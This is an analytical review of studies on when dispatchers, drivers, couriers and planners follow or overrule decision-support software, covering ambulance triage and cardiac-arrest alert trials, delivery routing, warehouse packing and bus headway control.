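Some dispatchers may have tried to get around the randomisation. The team excluded 350 comparisons in which the dispatcher compared the same patients again before sending any of them an ambulance. Of these, 200 had first been assigned to the group without advice, compared with about 175 expected from an even split. This suggests that dispatchers who got no advice sometimes repeated the comparison to get it. This is a flaw in the trial, but also a sign that some dispatchers wanted the advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

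The effect is still plausible despite these problems. Before the trial, the team used pilot data and simulation to predict that the model would be right 5 percentage points more often than dispatchers, and the gain from advice was close to that. The model also kept working for almost four years, with two updates on newer data and no sign of steady decline. A second trial, with enough queues and better protection against repeated attempts, would be more informative than further analysis of this one.

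### Overrides and the confidence mark

Dispatchers who saw the model's advice chose its top patient in 80.9 percent of queues. Dispatchers who couldn't see the advice chose the same patient 54.0 percent of the time, so the advice shifted about 27 choices in every 100. The monthly figures showed no clear rise or fall in how often dispatchers followed the advice, which might have happened if their trust in the model had changed during the trial.

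Dispatchers overrode the model in the other 19.1 percent of queues, or about 126 of the 660 with advice. The team estimated that always following the model would have raised the share of right choices from 68.3 to 72.2 percent, a gain of about 26 queues. All of that gain would have come from the overrides, in which dispatchers sometimes picked the sicker patient but more often picked the less sick one.

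The display was partly meant to help dispatchers tell good recommendations from doubtful ones. The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it wasn't, and the colour was informative. The model's top patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5 percent of the red cases and 67.4 percent of the orange ones. Yet dispatchers followed 81.7 percent of red marks and 80.3 percent of orange marks, a difference that could easily be chance.

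Overrides lowered the share of right choices by 3.9 points, and 3.5 of those points came from cases in which a red mark showed high confidence. If the dispatchers had followed every red mark and changed nothing else, the share would have been 71.8 percent. Following every orange mark as well would have added only 0.4 points. The team made these estimates after the trial, from perhaps 50 or 60 overrides of red marks, so the exact split could change a good deal in a larger sample.

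The 71.8 percent figure resembles a result of selective automation, in which software decides the easy cases and people decide the hard ones. But the dispatchers who decided the orange cases had seen the model's recommendation and followed it four times out of five. The figure therefore doesn't show how well they would have done without a suggestion, or whether the operator could automate half the work with almost no loss of performance.

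### Why 72.2 percent is not a score for software alone

Dispatchers screened the queues before the model made any recommendation. Under the trial's rules, they had to leave out a queue if the patients' locations or something at the scene affected the choice. A patient lying outdoors in the cold might need the ambulance first despite a lower medical risk, while one with a nurse at the bedside might be able to wait. They also left out queues in which the calls had come in more than 30 minutes apart.

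These are cases where a person is likely to have private information, or where medical risk is not the only consideration. Software working alone would have to recognise and decide these cases too. The score doesn't include each patient's distance from the free ambulance, so the patient with the highest score could be an hour's drive away. The 72.2 percent figure applies only to patients whom a dispatcher had already judged comparable.

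Dispatchers may have left many queues out of the trial, though the number is uncertain. During the trial, 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance, which usually means that too few ambulances were available, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients.

The estimate may also be biased in the model's favor because crews measured vital signs when they arrived, not when the dispatcher made the decision. When a dispatcher overrode the model, the patient the model would have prioritized waited longer for an ambulance. If patients tend to get worse while they wait, that patient would look sicker on the crew's arrival than at the time of the decision, making the override look more mistaken than it was. The same problem affects the trial's main comparison, but there it applies to both groups.

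All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged low priority, so the results provide little evidence about heart attacks or major injuries. Nurses also took the calls, which is unusual. Spangler and colleagues expect that a model of similar quality would help more in centres where call-takers have less medical training. That is plausible, though such call-takers might write poorer notes for the model to use.

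### Alerts during cardiac arrest calls

A cardiac arrest leaves much less time for advice because the patient's heart has stopped pumping blood. The caller may be able to give chest compressions if the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains what to do.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software transcribed the calls and passed the text to a classifier. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the whole conversation so far. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system randomly showed or hid an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

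The software identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest that the Danish registry later confirmed. The software flagged 85.0 percent of these arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. It was also about 20 seconds faster on average.

Showing the alert to dispatchers made little difference. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1 percent) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) when they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8 percent of calls with the alert and 61.9 percent without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

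These recognition rates are well above the 77.5 percent for all arrests, probably because the analysis left out every arrest the software had missed, and calls clear enough for the software were usually clear to a dispatcher too. An alert could therefore add less than the software's advantage across all calls suggested. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. But dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests in the analysis, so even perfect recognition would have improved the rate by only 9.5 points.

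A standard calculation from the trial's figures gives a 95 percent range for the effect of alerts, from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out a gain of 3 or 4 points, which would be worth having in a condition this deadly, so it doesn't show that alerts are useless.

With the alert visible, dispatchers recognised 296 arrests but started compression instructions in only 206 calls. Better detection software alone would not help the other 90 patients, because dispatchers had already recognised their arrests.

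### The price of obeying every alert

If dispatchers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They had missed 22 of these with the alert on the screen and 32 because the system had hidden the alert. But they would also have acted on 4,283 false alerts. In 2,764 of these cases, the patient had received a full cardiac arrest response anyway. In the other 1,519, dispatchers would have had to send an extra one.

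$$\frac{1{,}519 \text{ extra emergency responses}}{54 \text{ more arrests recognised}} \approx 28 \text{ per arrest}$$

This ratio is rough because the 54 come only from calls in the main analysis, which excluded some genuine arrests, such as those where chest compressions had started before the call. It also counts recognised arrests, and the trial doesn't show how many of those patients would have survived. Still, it is more useful to an operator than the software's 85 percent.

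Whether 28 is too many depends on how busy the ambulances are. Over the whole trial, emergency ambulance responses would have risen by 2.7 percent, from 56,449 to 57,968, or about three more a day. A service with spare ambulances might accept that. In a service with queues like Uppsala's, each false alarm could delay help for someone else. A full response in Copenhagen also ties up a vehicle with a doctor on board.

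Most of the software's alerts were false because cardiac arrests are rare. It wrongly flagged only 2.6 percent of the calls that weren't cardiac arrests, but there were nearly 168,000 of those calls, so it produced about 4,400 false alerts. It flagged only about 940 real arrests, which means 17.8 percent of its alerts were correct. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were correct 55.8 percent of the time.

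Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and that more training might have helped. They also recommend reducing the false alerts, which seems more promising. A dispatcher who has seen four false alerts for every real one has a reason to rely on the caller's answers instead. Training dispatchers to follow the alerts anyway would help them recognize some of the 54 extra cardiac arrests, but with the drawbacks described above.

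*To explain or not to explain?* also points out that the alert came with no explanation or estimate of confidence, so dispatchers had nothing to help them decide when to defer to it. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers had a colour-coded confidence label but followed the advice equally often whichever colour it showed, which suggests that a simple label may not be enough. Telling dispatchers how often each colour had been right might work better, but that would need its own test.

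The software also processed only 74.7 percent of the 226,130 calls Copenhagen received during the trial, because the server was too small for the load. The missing calls included arrests in about the same proportion as the rest, so the 85.0 percent figure is fair for the calls it processed. Across all calls, though, an alert could have appeared for only about 63 percent of arrests (0.747 × 85). This is lower than the dispatchers' 77.5 percent, so replacing their judgement with this system would have led to fewer arrests being found, unless people had taken over whenever the server fell behind.

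Even when the software processed a call, it could miss a cardiac arrest for reasons that affected some callers more than others. A later analysis of the same system by the Copenhagen team, summarised by Lee and colleagues, linked missed arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. Dispatchers struggle with such calls too, but unlike the software, they can ask the caller to look again or describe the breathing.

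Current speech software may well do better than a system from 2018. Fewer false alerts would make following them less wasteful and might make dispatchers more willing to do so. No trial in the review by Lee and colleagues has tested this with dispatchers on live calls.

### Why the Swedish advice had more effect

The Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to ask for advice when they had to choose between a few named patients. The recommendation was often right, and they had little else to go on. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared in the middle of a conversation and was usually wrong. The dispatcher was also already listening for the same signs. These differences probably explain more than any general willingness of Swedes or Danes to trust a computer, but two trials can't separate their effects.

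Spangler and colleagues conclude from both trials that services need to learn how to build trust in such tools. This fits their own results better than the Danish ones. In Sweden, following the model more often would probably have improved the choices with no obvious drawback, at least for the queues in the trial. In Copenhagen, dispatchers who trusted the model more would have found more cardiac arrests but sent out many more ambulances, and a service could reasonably decide against that.

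### Complex events

A dispatcher's willingness to use software can also vary from one event to the next. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026), a study from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, examined emergency medical dispatchers who had a system that assigns ambulances automatically. As events became more complex, they used the system less and assigned more ambulances by hand.

This is a problem for operators who buy such software to help with the hardest decisions. The study interprets the pattern as a matter of trust and of how well dispatchers can see what the system is doing. Railway signallers described something similar in *Understanding Is Key*. They agreed that their automatic route-setting system worked well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption, when they had the most to do.

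But the dispatchers may have been right to take over. A complex event, such as a crash with several casualties, often involves facts that the system lacks, and the best response may depend on what crews report from the scene. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the results of manual and automatic assignments in equally complex events, because how often dispatchers use the system doesn't show which assignments were better.

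Swedish dispatchers overrode the model about as often when it was strong as when it was weak, which is a reason not to assume that dispatchers always know when to take over. Software can handle a case well even if a person finds it difficult, and can misread one that seems simple. An operator who wants people to handle the exceptions should check that they do better than the software on the cases they take over.

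A system's average acceptance rate can also mislead a manager. Suppose dispatchers accept the automatic assignment in 95 percent of simple events and 40 percent of complex ones, and nine events in ten are simple. The overall rate is then 89.5 percent, which looks like broad acceptance, even though dispatchers reject the assignment in most complex events, the ones the system was meant to help with.

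### Which decision should software help with?

Both trials began with a finished model and then looked at what dispatchers did with it. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) instead studied a Welsh control room before building anything, to find out which decision software could best assist.

The control room sends teams by helicopter or car to provide intensive care at the scene of an accident or illness. The ambulance service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and about 15 lead to a dispatch of this kind. A clinician and an allocator, who helps coordinate the teams, monitor the calls for all of Wales in 12-hour shifts. A researcher spent more than 50 hours immersed in this work and about as long in meetings and discussions, and recorded the pair's interactions over 22 hours of shifts.

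Wilson and colleagues describe the work as three decisions:

| Decision | What the staff have to go on | How many calls get this far |
|---|---|---|
| View: open the call? | One line in a list | All of them |
| Interrogate: listen in or contact the scene? | The call-taker's notes | More than half |
| Dispatch: send a team? | Live speech, sometimes video | Fewer than 2 percent |

The researchers recommend helping dispatchers decide which calls to view. The list can hold 100 calls at quiet times and 250 at busy ones, but fewer than 50 fit on a screen. Calls move up and down as new information arrives, and dispatchers lose their place whenever they turn to the radio or another screen. The two dispatchers spoke to each other or to someone else about once every two minutes, and when both were busy with a team in the field, they might not look at the list for half an hour. A small score beside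 each call could help them find their place again without interrupting them.

This is also the easiest decision to support technically, since the information is already in one system. Software that recommended dispatches would need live speech, the weather and the position of every team, among other things. Staff keep some of the necessary information in their heads or on paper, such as which team has an equipment problem or which hospital is short of beds, and typing it all in would take time away from patients.

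An earlier attempt to help with the list had failed, however. The ambulance service let its call-takers flag calls that might need a critical care team. They flagged many calls that didn't need one and missed many that did, so the control room just had more to check, and the service eventually removed the flags. An inaccurate machine score would fail in the same way as these human flags.

Staff were much more reluctant to accept advice on the dispatch itself. They said that to oversee such a recommendation properly, they would have to review the evidence behind it, which would mean repeating much of the work. A colleague can explain a judgement in a few words and answer a challenge at once, but staff expected software to give long explanations and need carefully worded questions. They also disliked the idea of it taking over the screen to show its evidence.

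The clinicians also doubted that software could investigate a call as they do. If a baby cries in the background of a call about a choking child, the clinician asks whether that baby is the patient. After a road accident, they may ask how far the cyclist landed from the van or whether the van has a dent. The answers can change the decision, but someone has to think of asking these questions.

The missing information about crews and hospitals is a practical obstacle that better software wouldn't remove unless somebody also recorded the facts. The objections to long explanations and clumsy conversation are weaker, because they are predictions about software the staff had not tried. They may already be out of date, since the language models of late 2026 can give short answers and ask follow-up questions. Staff preferences still matter, because people who distrust a tool may not use it, but they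 are not evidence about whether its recommendations would be right.

It would be hard to tell whether the staff were right, even after the event. Records show whether a team gave critical care at the scene, but a patient who dies before the team can act looks the same in the data as one who never needed them. A patient who should have had a team but didn't is even harder to find. Whether a call was worth opening also depends on what else was happening, since staff open more calls on a quiet day. Wilson and colleagues therefore regard the judgement of experienced staff as the best available standard. A model trained on those judgements could save staff time, but it would probably also learn to miss what they miss.

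The case for starting with a score on the list, rather than a recommended dispatch, depends on staff continuing to look beyond the score. With a score, people still make two more decisions before a team leaves, which protects against sending a team unnecessarily. But those decisions don't protect a patient whose call scores too low if busy staff stop opening low-scoring calls. Wilson and colleagues suggest that clinicians could review a small sample of disagreements with the software in each shift. To catch calls that were scored too low, the sample would have to include calls that nobody had opened.

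## Are drivers and planners right to overrule the software?

Drivers and planners are sometimes right to overrule the software, depending mostly on why they do it. They may have information that the software lacks, or care about a goal it doesn't include, such as safety, fairness or a colleague's workload. They may also be mistaken or following a habit.

All three reasons can lead to the same override. In the three-van example, a dispatcher who swaps vans A and B may know about the locked gate, may want to keep van B's driver away from a customer who was abusive last week, or may always send the nearest van. The system records the same swap in each case. The swap saves seven minutes if the gate is locked and adds seven if it is open. In the case of the abusive customer, travel times can't show whether protecting the driver is worth the extra seven minutes.

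### A trial that ignored some overrides

The best evidence comes from car parts retail rather than delivery. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American retailer whose software recommended removing underperforming products from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer wanted to know whether the buyers were acting out of pride or had information the software lacked.

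For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products. A product could therefore stay on the shelf in one store and disappear from another, which made it possible to compare the buyers' choices with the software's. Most studies of overrides can't make this comparison because once a person overrules the software, nobody sees how its choice would have turned out.

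The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products, and the software did better on those.

The buyers' advantage with new products may come from their contact with manufacturers. The software forecasts demand partly from a product's sales history, and a new part has none. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer, so these manufacturers are the first to see which parts sell. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers talk to them all the time.

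*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in a large retailer's forecasts. Managers improved the forecasts by overriding them selectively when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides could make the results worse when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

For a delivery depot, the equivalent of a new product might be a housing estate that last year's records don't cover. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher's override is more likely to help there than on a round the software has planned 300 times. Banning overrides would have raised the car-parts retailer's profits overall, but it would also have lost the gains that overrides brought on new products.

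### Shanghai couriers and the nearest stop

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) studied couriers' choices in 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai, using data from Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For each of 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops, the paper computed the order of stops with the shortest predicted travel time.

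The courier's next stop matched the computed one 47 percent of the time. They matched 65 percent of the time with two parcels left and less than 30 percent with 14 or more. Much of that drop is unavoidable, since a random choice would match half the time with two stops left and less often with more.

Couriers strongly preferred nearby stops. They were 1.65 times as likely to choose a stop if it was next on the computed route, other things being equal. But if that stop was more than about 37 percent farther away than another, in both distance and time, they would probably go to the other one.

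The habit of always driving to the nearest remaining stop can lengthen a route. For example, a courier on a straight road might have one stop 2 minutes to the east, another 8 minutes to the east and a third 3 minutes to the west. Choosing the nearest stop each time means driving 2 minutes east, 5 minutes back to the western stop and 11 minutes to the last one, for a total of 18 minutes. Starting with the western stop and then driving east takes 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes.

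The couriers' routes were a median 54 percent longer in predicted travel time than the computed optimum. Only 6.2 percent of them were at least as fast as it. The median excess was 29 percent on short routes and 80 percent on long ones. It was almost the same for new and experienced couriers, but new couriers had more of the very slow routes. (The dividing line was 11 days of previous work, so "experienced" covers nearly everyone who had finished a second week or so.)

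Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that departing from the optimum usually harms performance. The couriers had not seen the optimum, however, so this finding does not show that couriers are wrong to overrule software.

### Why the Shanghai result is weaker than it looks

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul don't know what advice, if any, the couriers saw. They worked out the optimal routes themselves from past records. Their study therefore tests how well couriers plan a route, not whether they are right to override the software.

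In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), a Chinese food courier told interviewers that the system's plan helped when there were many orders and it was hard to know which to deliver first. Parcel couriers in Shanghai, by contrast, matched the computed route least often when they had the most parcels left. One courier's account is weak evidence, but we would expect this difference if the parcel couriers had no such plan on their screens.

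The travel times are also uncertain. The researchers trained a model to predict speeds from the couriers' past deliveries, and those speeds include the time spent handing over parcels. The median prediction was 2.85 kilometres an hour, slower than walking. On deliveries outside its training data, the model explained about 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed.

An optimiser picks the route with the lowest predicted time, so it tends to pick routes whose times the model has underestimated. This makes the computed route look better than it is. Suppose two routes both take 60 minutes, but the model predicts 50 for one and 70 for the other. The optimiser picks the first, and a courier who drives the second appears to be 40 percent slower. With up to 19 stops, there are vastly more possible routes and so more chances for such an error. Nobody drove the computed routes to test them,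 so their real times are unknown.

The couriers' own routes took a median 51 percent longer than the model predicted for those routes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul argue that if couriers were dodging traffic, those who took routes that looked long should have beaten the predicted times. They found no such link. This is reasonable evidence that the couriers weren't using better knowledge of traffic, but it is weak evidence on whether they used other private information, such as which office closes at noon or which customer is never home before six. The data contained nothing about customers or parcels that could settle that question.

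The preference for nearby stops is probably real, since it also appeared when the researchers computed the shortest routes instead of the fastest. But a company shouldn't read the 54 percent as the time it would save if its couriers followed the software's routes.

### Treating drivers as experts

In 2021, Amazon and MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics launched the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge on the idea that a driver who departs from the plan often knows something the planners don't. They gave competitors thousands of real routes and asked them to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what drivers know about, such as good parking spots, petrol stations and streets that are narrow or slow.

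Following a driver's preference may add little time. In *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found an order of stops for one route in the Amazon data that would take 172 minutes. The Amazon driver's order took 177, or about 3 percent longer. A third order, which resembled the driver's more closely than the first, took 174.5. This is only one route, but five extra minutes is a small delay if the driver's order allows easier parking or a safer street.

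Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recover drivers' preferences through inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation starts with the cost of each leg and finds the cheapest route. Inverse optimisation starts with the routes that people chose and looks for the costs that would make those routes the cheapest. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a driver minimises

$$\theta\cdot x=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\theta_{ij}x_{ij}$$

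where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the route goes straight from stop $i$ to stop $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the unknown cost that the driver attaches to that leg. This cost may include the travel time, the risk of a parking fine and anything else the driver cares about. The software learns the costs in a loop:

1. It starts with a guess at the cost of every leg.
2. It takes one past route and looks for a cheaper alternative under the current costs.
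3. It lowers the cost of legs that only the driver used and raises the cost of legs that only the alternative used, without letting any cost fall below zero.
4. It moves on to another past route and repeats the process until its own routes resemble the drivers'.

The loop reduces this measure of error:

$$\ell(\theta)=\theta\cdot\hat{x}-\min_{x}\left\{\theta\cdot x-\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_1\right\}$$

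Here $\hat{x}$ is the driver's route and $x$ is any possible route. The last term counts the legs that appear in one of the two routes but not the other. It requires the driver's route to cost less than each alternative by a margin that grows with the number of differing legs. Without this term, the software could get a perfect score by setting every cost to zero, since all routes would then tie for the lowest cost.

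Suppose a driver can take a leg past a school in 20 minutes or a leg around it in 25, and always goes around. The two routes differ by two legs, one from each, so the error is 25 − (20 − 2) = 7. The software lowers the weight of the leg around the school from 25 to 21.5 and raises the weight of the leg past it from 20 to 23.5, so the error becomes 21.5 − (23.5 − 2) = 0. The software will now plan routes around the school, although nobody has entered the school in its data.

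Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues used the Amazon data to learn drivers' preferences between zones of a city instead of addresses. Their model's score would have ranked second among the 48 models in the final. The winning team looked up similar past routes and extracted rules about which stops belonged together and which came first. The teams in second and third place multiplied the travel times between some zones to discourage moves that drivers tended to avoid.

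### Learning the choice without the reason

The Amazon challenge scored software on how closely its routes resembled those of experienced drivers, so it can't show whether those drivers were right. Inverse optimisation has the same limit, because it finds costs that explain a choice whether the choice came from knowledge or habit. If a driver avoids a school because parents block the street at three o'clock, the learned cost is useful at three but causes a needless detour at eleven, unless the model includes the time of day. If the driver started avoiding the street because of roadworks that ended last year, the software will preserve a detour that is no longer needed. The same method applied to the Shanghai data would learn to send couriers to the nearest stop.

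Mesa and colleagues also think that learning from drivers works well when the drivers' routes began as software plans, and less well when no software was involved. This suggests that a model trained on drivers' routes may partly be learning the old software's plans. They propose computing several routes that trade travel time against resemblance to past routes and letting a manager choose.

Some companies already feed overrides back into the software. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) describes a system for planning log transport. Planners had been spending an average of one to two hours a day editing the computed routes to fit informal conventions. The new system learns these conventions from the plans that were carried out. Planners can still edit the result, and the system is retrained weekly to include their latest changes.

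Planners should benefit from no longer having to make the same correction every morning, but bad conventions enter the training data the same way good ones do. The main test of the system checks whether its plans follow the conventions and need less editing, so the test wouldn't reveal a convention that wastes an hour a day. The designers also expect the system to make plans more consistent between planners, which could spread one planner's habit to everyone else.

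Still, there is a case for putting drivers' knowledge into the plan before the van leaves. Shao and Cheng (2023) point out in *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* that changing the route on the road may increase fuel use or delivery time, and that the new route may not match the order in which the depot packed the parcels. A driver who reverses the route for a good reason could spend the morning searching for parcels at the wrong end of the van.

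### Advice that anticipates the override

Cainiao tested whether it could improve its warehouse software by predicting when workers would overrule it. The software tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

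The researchers distinguish two causes of deviations. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't carry out the instructions exactly, or doesn't want to. For example, a computer can find an arrangement that fills a box almost completely, but a person may need several attempts to reproduce it.

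The team built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a two-week experiment in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, Cainiao randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, according to the journal's summary of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. Packing them took 4.5 percent less time on average. (Another summary by Van Mieghem and colleagues gives the fall as 30.1 to 24.5 percent, which is practically the same.)

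The time saving matters more than the fall in overrides. If the software suggests a larger box from the start, a worker who would have taken one anyway no longer counts as overriding it, even though the package goes in the same box. The shorter packing time shows that the work itself improved. A full account would also include the cost of any extra cardboard and van space.

The same approach could work for routes. Suppose the shortest plan takes 60 minutes, but drivers abandon it half the time and then take 80. The average is 70. A 65-minute plan that drivers follow nine times out of ten averages 66.5, so the longer plan takes less time on average. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul similarly propose giving couriers routes that avoid long stretches between stops and showing them only two or three good choices for the next stop. They say that this needs an experiment, and it does, because a courier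 who can't see the other stops can't use private information about them.

### Goals that the software leaves out

Planners sometimes override software decisions they know are correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports this from interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years and had come to trust it despite its faults.

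"Correct" here can only mean correct by the software's own goals. A planner who gives a tired driver an easier round may raise the day's costs and still be right, if the company also cares about tired drivers. But the planner may also be playing favourites, since someone else has to take the hard round. A rule in the software, such as a weekly limit on hard rounds per driver, would protect every driver and be easier to check. Until the company adds one, the planner's override may be a driver's only protection.

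On Chicago's buses, the competing goals were the drivers' own. Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao (2025), in *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control*, tested software that recommended how long to hold a bus at a stop so that the gaps between buses stayed even. Uneven gaps make passengers wait longer, because more of them arrive during the long gaps:

$$\text{average wait}=\frac{g}{2}+\frac{s^2}{2g}$$

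Here $g$ is the average gap and $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If a bus comes every 8 minutes, the average wait is 4 minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 14 minutes, the average gap is still 8, but the average wait is 6.25. A simple rule is to hold a bus for half the difference between the gap behind it and the gap in front. A bus 2 minutes behind the one in front and 14 minutes ahead of the one behind would be held for 6 minutes, which makes both gaps 8.

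The system offered this rule as a backup. Its main recommendations came from a reinforcement learning model, which its designers trained in a simulator where drivers held for 50 to 100 percent of the instructed time. Supervisors at the stops passed the instructions to the drivers.

Drivers often didn't comply. In the first pilot, a week on route 81 in October 2022, they left within 45 seconds of the instructed time in 28 of 80 cases, or 35 percent. They were less likely to follow an instruction the further it was from the timetable, and when they didn't follow it, they tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. In the second pilot, two weeks on route 66 in November 2023, they complied 56.9 percent of the time, but that figure is less certain because the researchers had to infer compliance from how long the bus stood at the stop.

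The drivers had understandable reasons for not complying. The Chicago Transit Authority normally enforces punctuality, and although it told drivers that it had paused this policy for the first pilot, they may have been reluctant to rely on that. Some also thought leaving late would shorten their break. On route 66, some stops were just before a traffic light, so a driver who waited could miss the green. On trips where the driver didn't comply, the driver tended to be more senior and may have had more confidence in their own judgement.

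Few of these reasons involve knowledge of how to reduce passengers' waits. Most of the refusals probably made passengers wait longer, but a driver who refuses because he expects a reprimand for lateness or the loss of a break is acting rationally. The transit authority could remove both reasons by changing how it judges punctuality and by guaranteeing breaks.

Waits still fell during both pilots:

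| Route and period | Average wait before | Average wait during | Trips a day before | Trips a day during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81, morning | 7.25 min | 6.62 min | 20.7 | 21.2 |
| 81, afternoon | 8.28 min | 6.63 min | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| 66, afternoon | 5.13 min | 4.83 min | 43.3 | 41.7 |

These results compare each pilot with the two weeks before it and don't come from randomised trials, so factors other than the software may explain some of the improvement. Route 81 had an extra supervisor for the week and about 6 percent more afternoon trips. Route 66's improvement was smaller but is more convincing, because the route had fewer trips than before.

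How refusals are spread among drivers may matter more than how many there are. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a simulation by Phillips and colleagues in which holding buses achieved 88 percent of its possible benefit with 50 percent compliance, as long as every driver was equally likely to comply. When the drivers of certain buses never complied, performance dropped substantially. A manager who sees 50 percent compliance should therefore check whether all the drivers comply half the time or half of them never do.

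### When is it algorithm aversion?

A high override rate doesn't prove algorithm aversion, because the advice may have been worse than the person's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* studied a large ride-hailing platform that began recommending locations to its drivers. The drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing.

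The study calls this aversion, but some of the drivers may have been right to ignore the advice. It also notes that algorithms with system-wide goals can conflict with the interests of the people who use them. If a platform sends ten drivers to a district to shorten riders' waits, the tenth may earn less by going. A driver who remembers a bad hour there has some evidence for staying away, although one hour is a small sample. Copying other drivers is a weaker reason, but those drivers may have seen where the riders are. To show aversion, a researcher would have to compare the earnings of similar drivers who did and didn't follow the advice.

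A clearer example comes from food delivery, where *Trust under Pressure* (Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) found that AI dispatch reduced accident rates by 60 percent, and by more among less experienced drivers. But drivers who had an accident while using the system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they had already used it heavily. One accident is weak evidence about whether a system makes driving safer on average, so these drivers were probably giving up real protection. Laboratory experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, summarised by Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, also found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its results.

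Software that changes too often can also lose people's trust. *Optimization-based Learning for Dynamic Load Planning in Trucking Service Networks* (2023) describes work with a large parcel carrier whose planners adjust an existing plan as the forecast volumes change. Many plans can be almost equally good, so a small change in the forecast may lead an optimiser to a completely different one. The system's designers expected planners to distrust such jumps, so they aimed for consistent plans. That distrust would be reasonable, since changing a plan takes work that a simple cost formula may leave out. The logistics experts in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* similarly complained that frequent efforts to improve their system made it harder to understand and control.

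Many workers are not averse to algorithms. In an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, described on the Olin Blog of Washington University's business school, workers thought an algorithm assigned tasks more fairly than a person did. Those who got their tasks from the algorithm also picked items 17 to 19 percent more efficiently.

Experience does not always make people resist advice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* reports a large randomised experiment at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, of a tool that helps shoppers find products in a store. The tool raised efficiency by 3.29 percent and quality by 3.83 percent, and experienced workers gained the most. It also helped less skilled workers catch up, but they needed experience to get the full benefit. The tool mattered more in complex tasks and under a high workload. By contrast, the ambulance dispatchers in *Between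 Compliance and Complexity* relied on their system less as events became more complex.

Instacart's experienced shoppers probably differed from Chicago's senior bus drivers because of what the software told them to do. Directions to the right shelf help a shopper finish a job they already want to finish, while a driver told to leave six minutes late risks losing a break or being reprimanded for the sake of passengers further down the line.

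### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An operator can start by recording each override as it happens. The record should include the software's proposal, the person's choice and a reason specific enough to check later, such as "gate locked until noon". A short list of reasons covers most cases: a fact about the road or site, a fact about the customer, safety, a colleague's workload, or a preference for a different order. People should give the reason before they know the result, or they may choose one that fits it. In Chicago, supervisors confirmed each instruction in an app, which let the researchers estimate how often drivers ignored the software, but the app didn't record why drivers ignored it.

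Some of the recorded reasons will be false. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite work by Arora and colleagues on delivery drivers who reported failed deliveries they had never attempted, especially when the customer was unlikely to complain. An operator can check a sample of overrides against photographs or location records. It also has to avoid punishing drivers for honest reasons, because drivers who get into trouble for writing "I preferred this order" will soon start inventing excuses such as locked gates.

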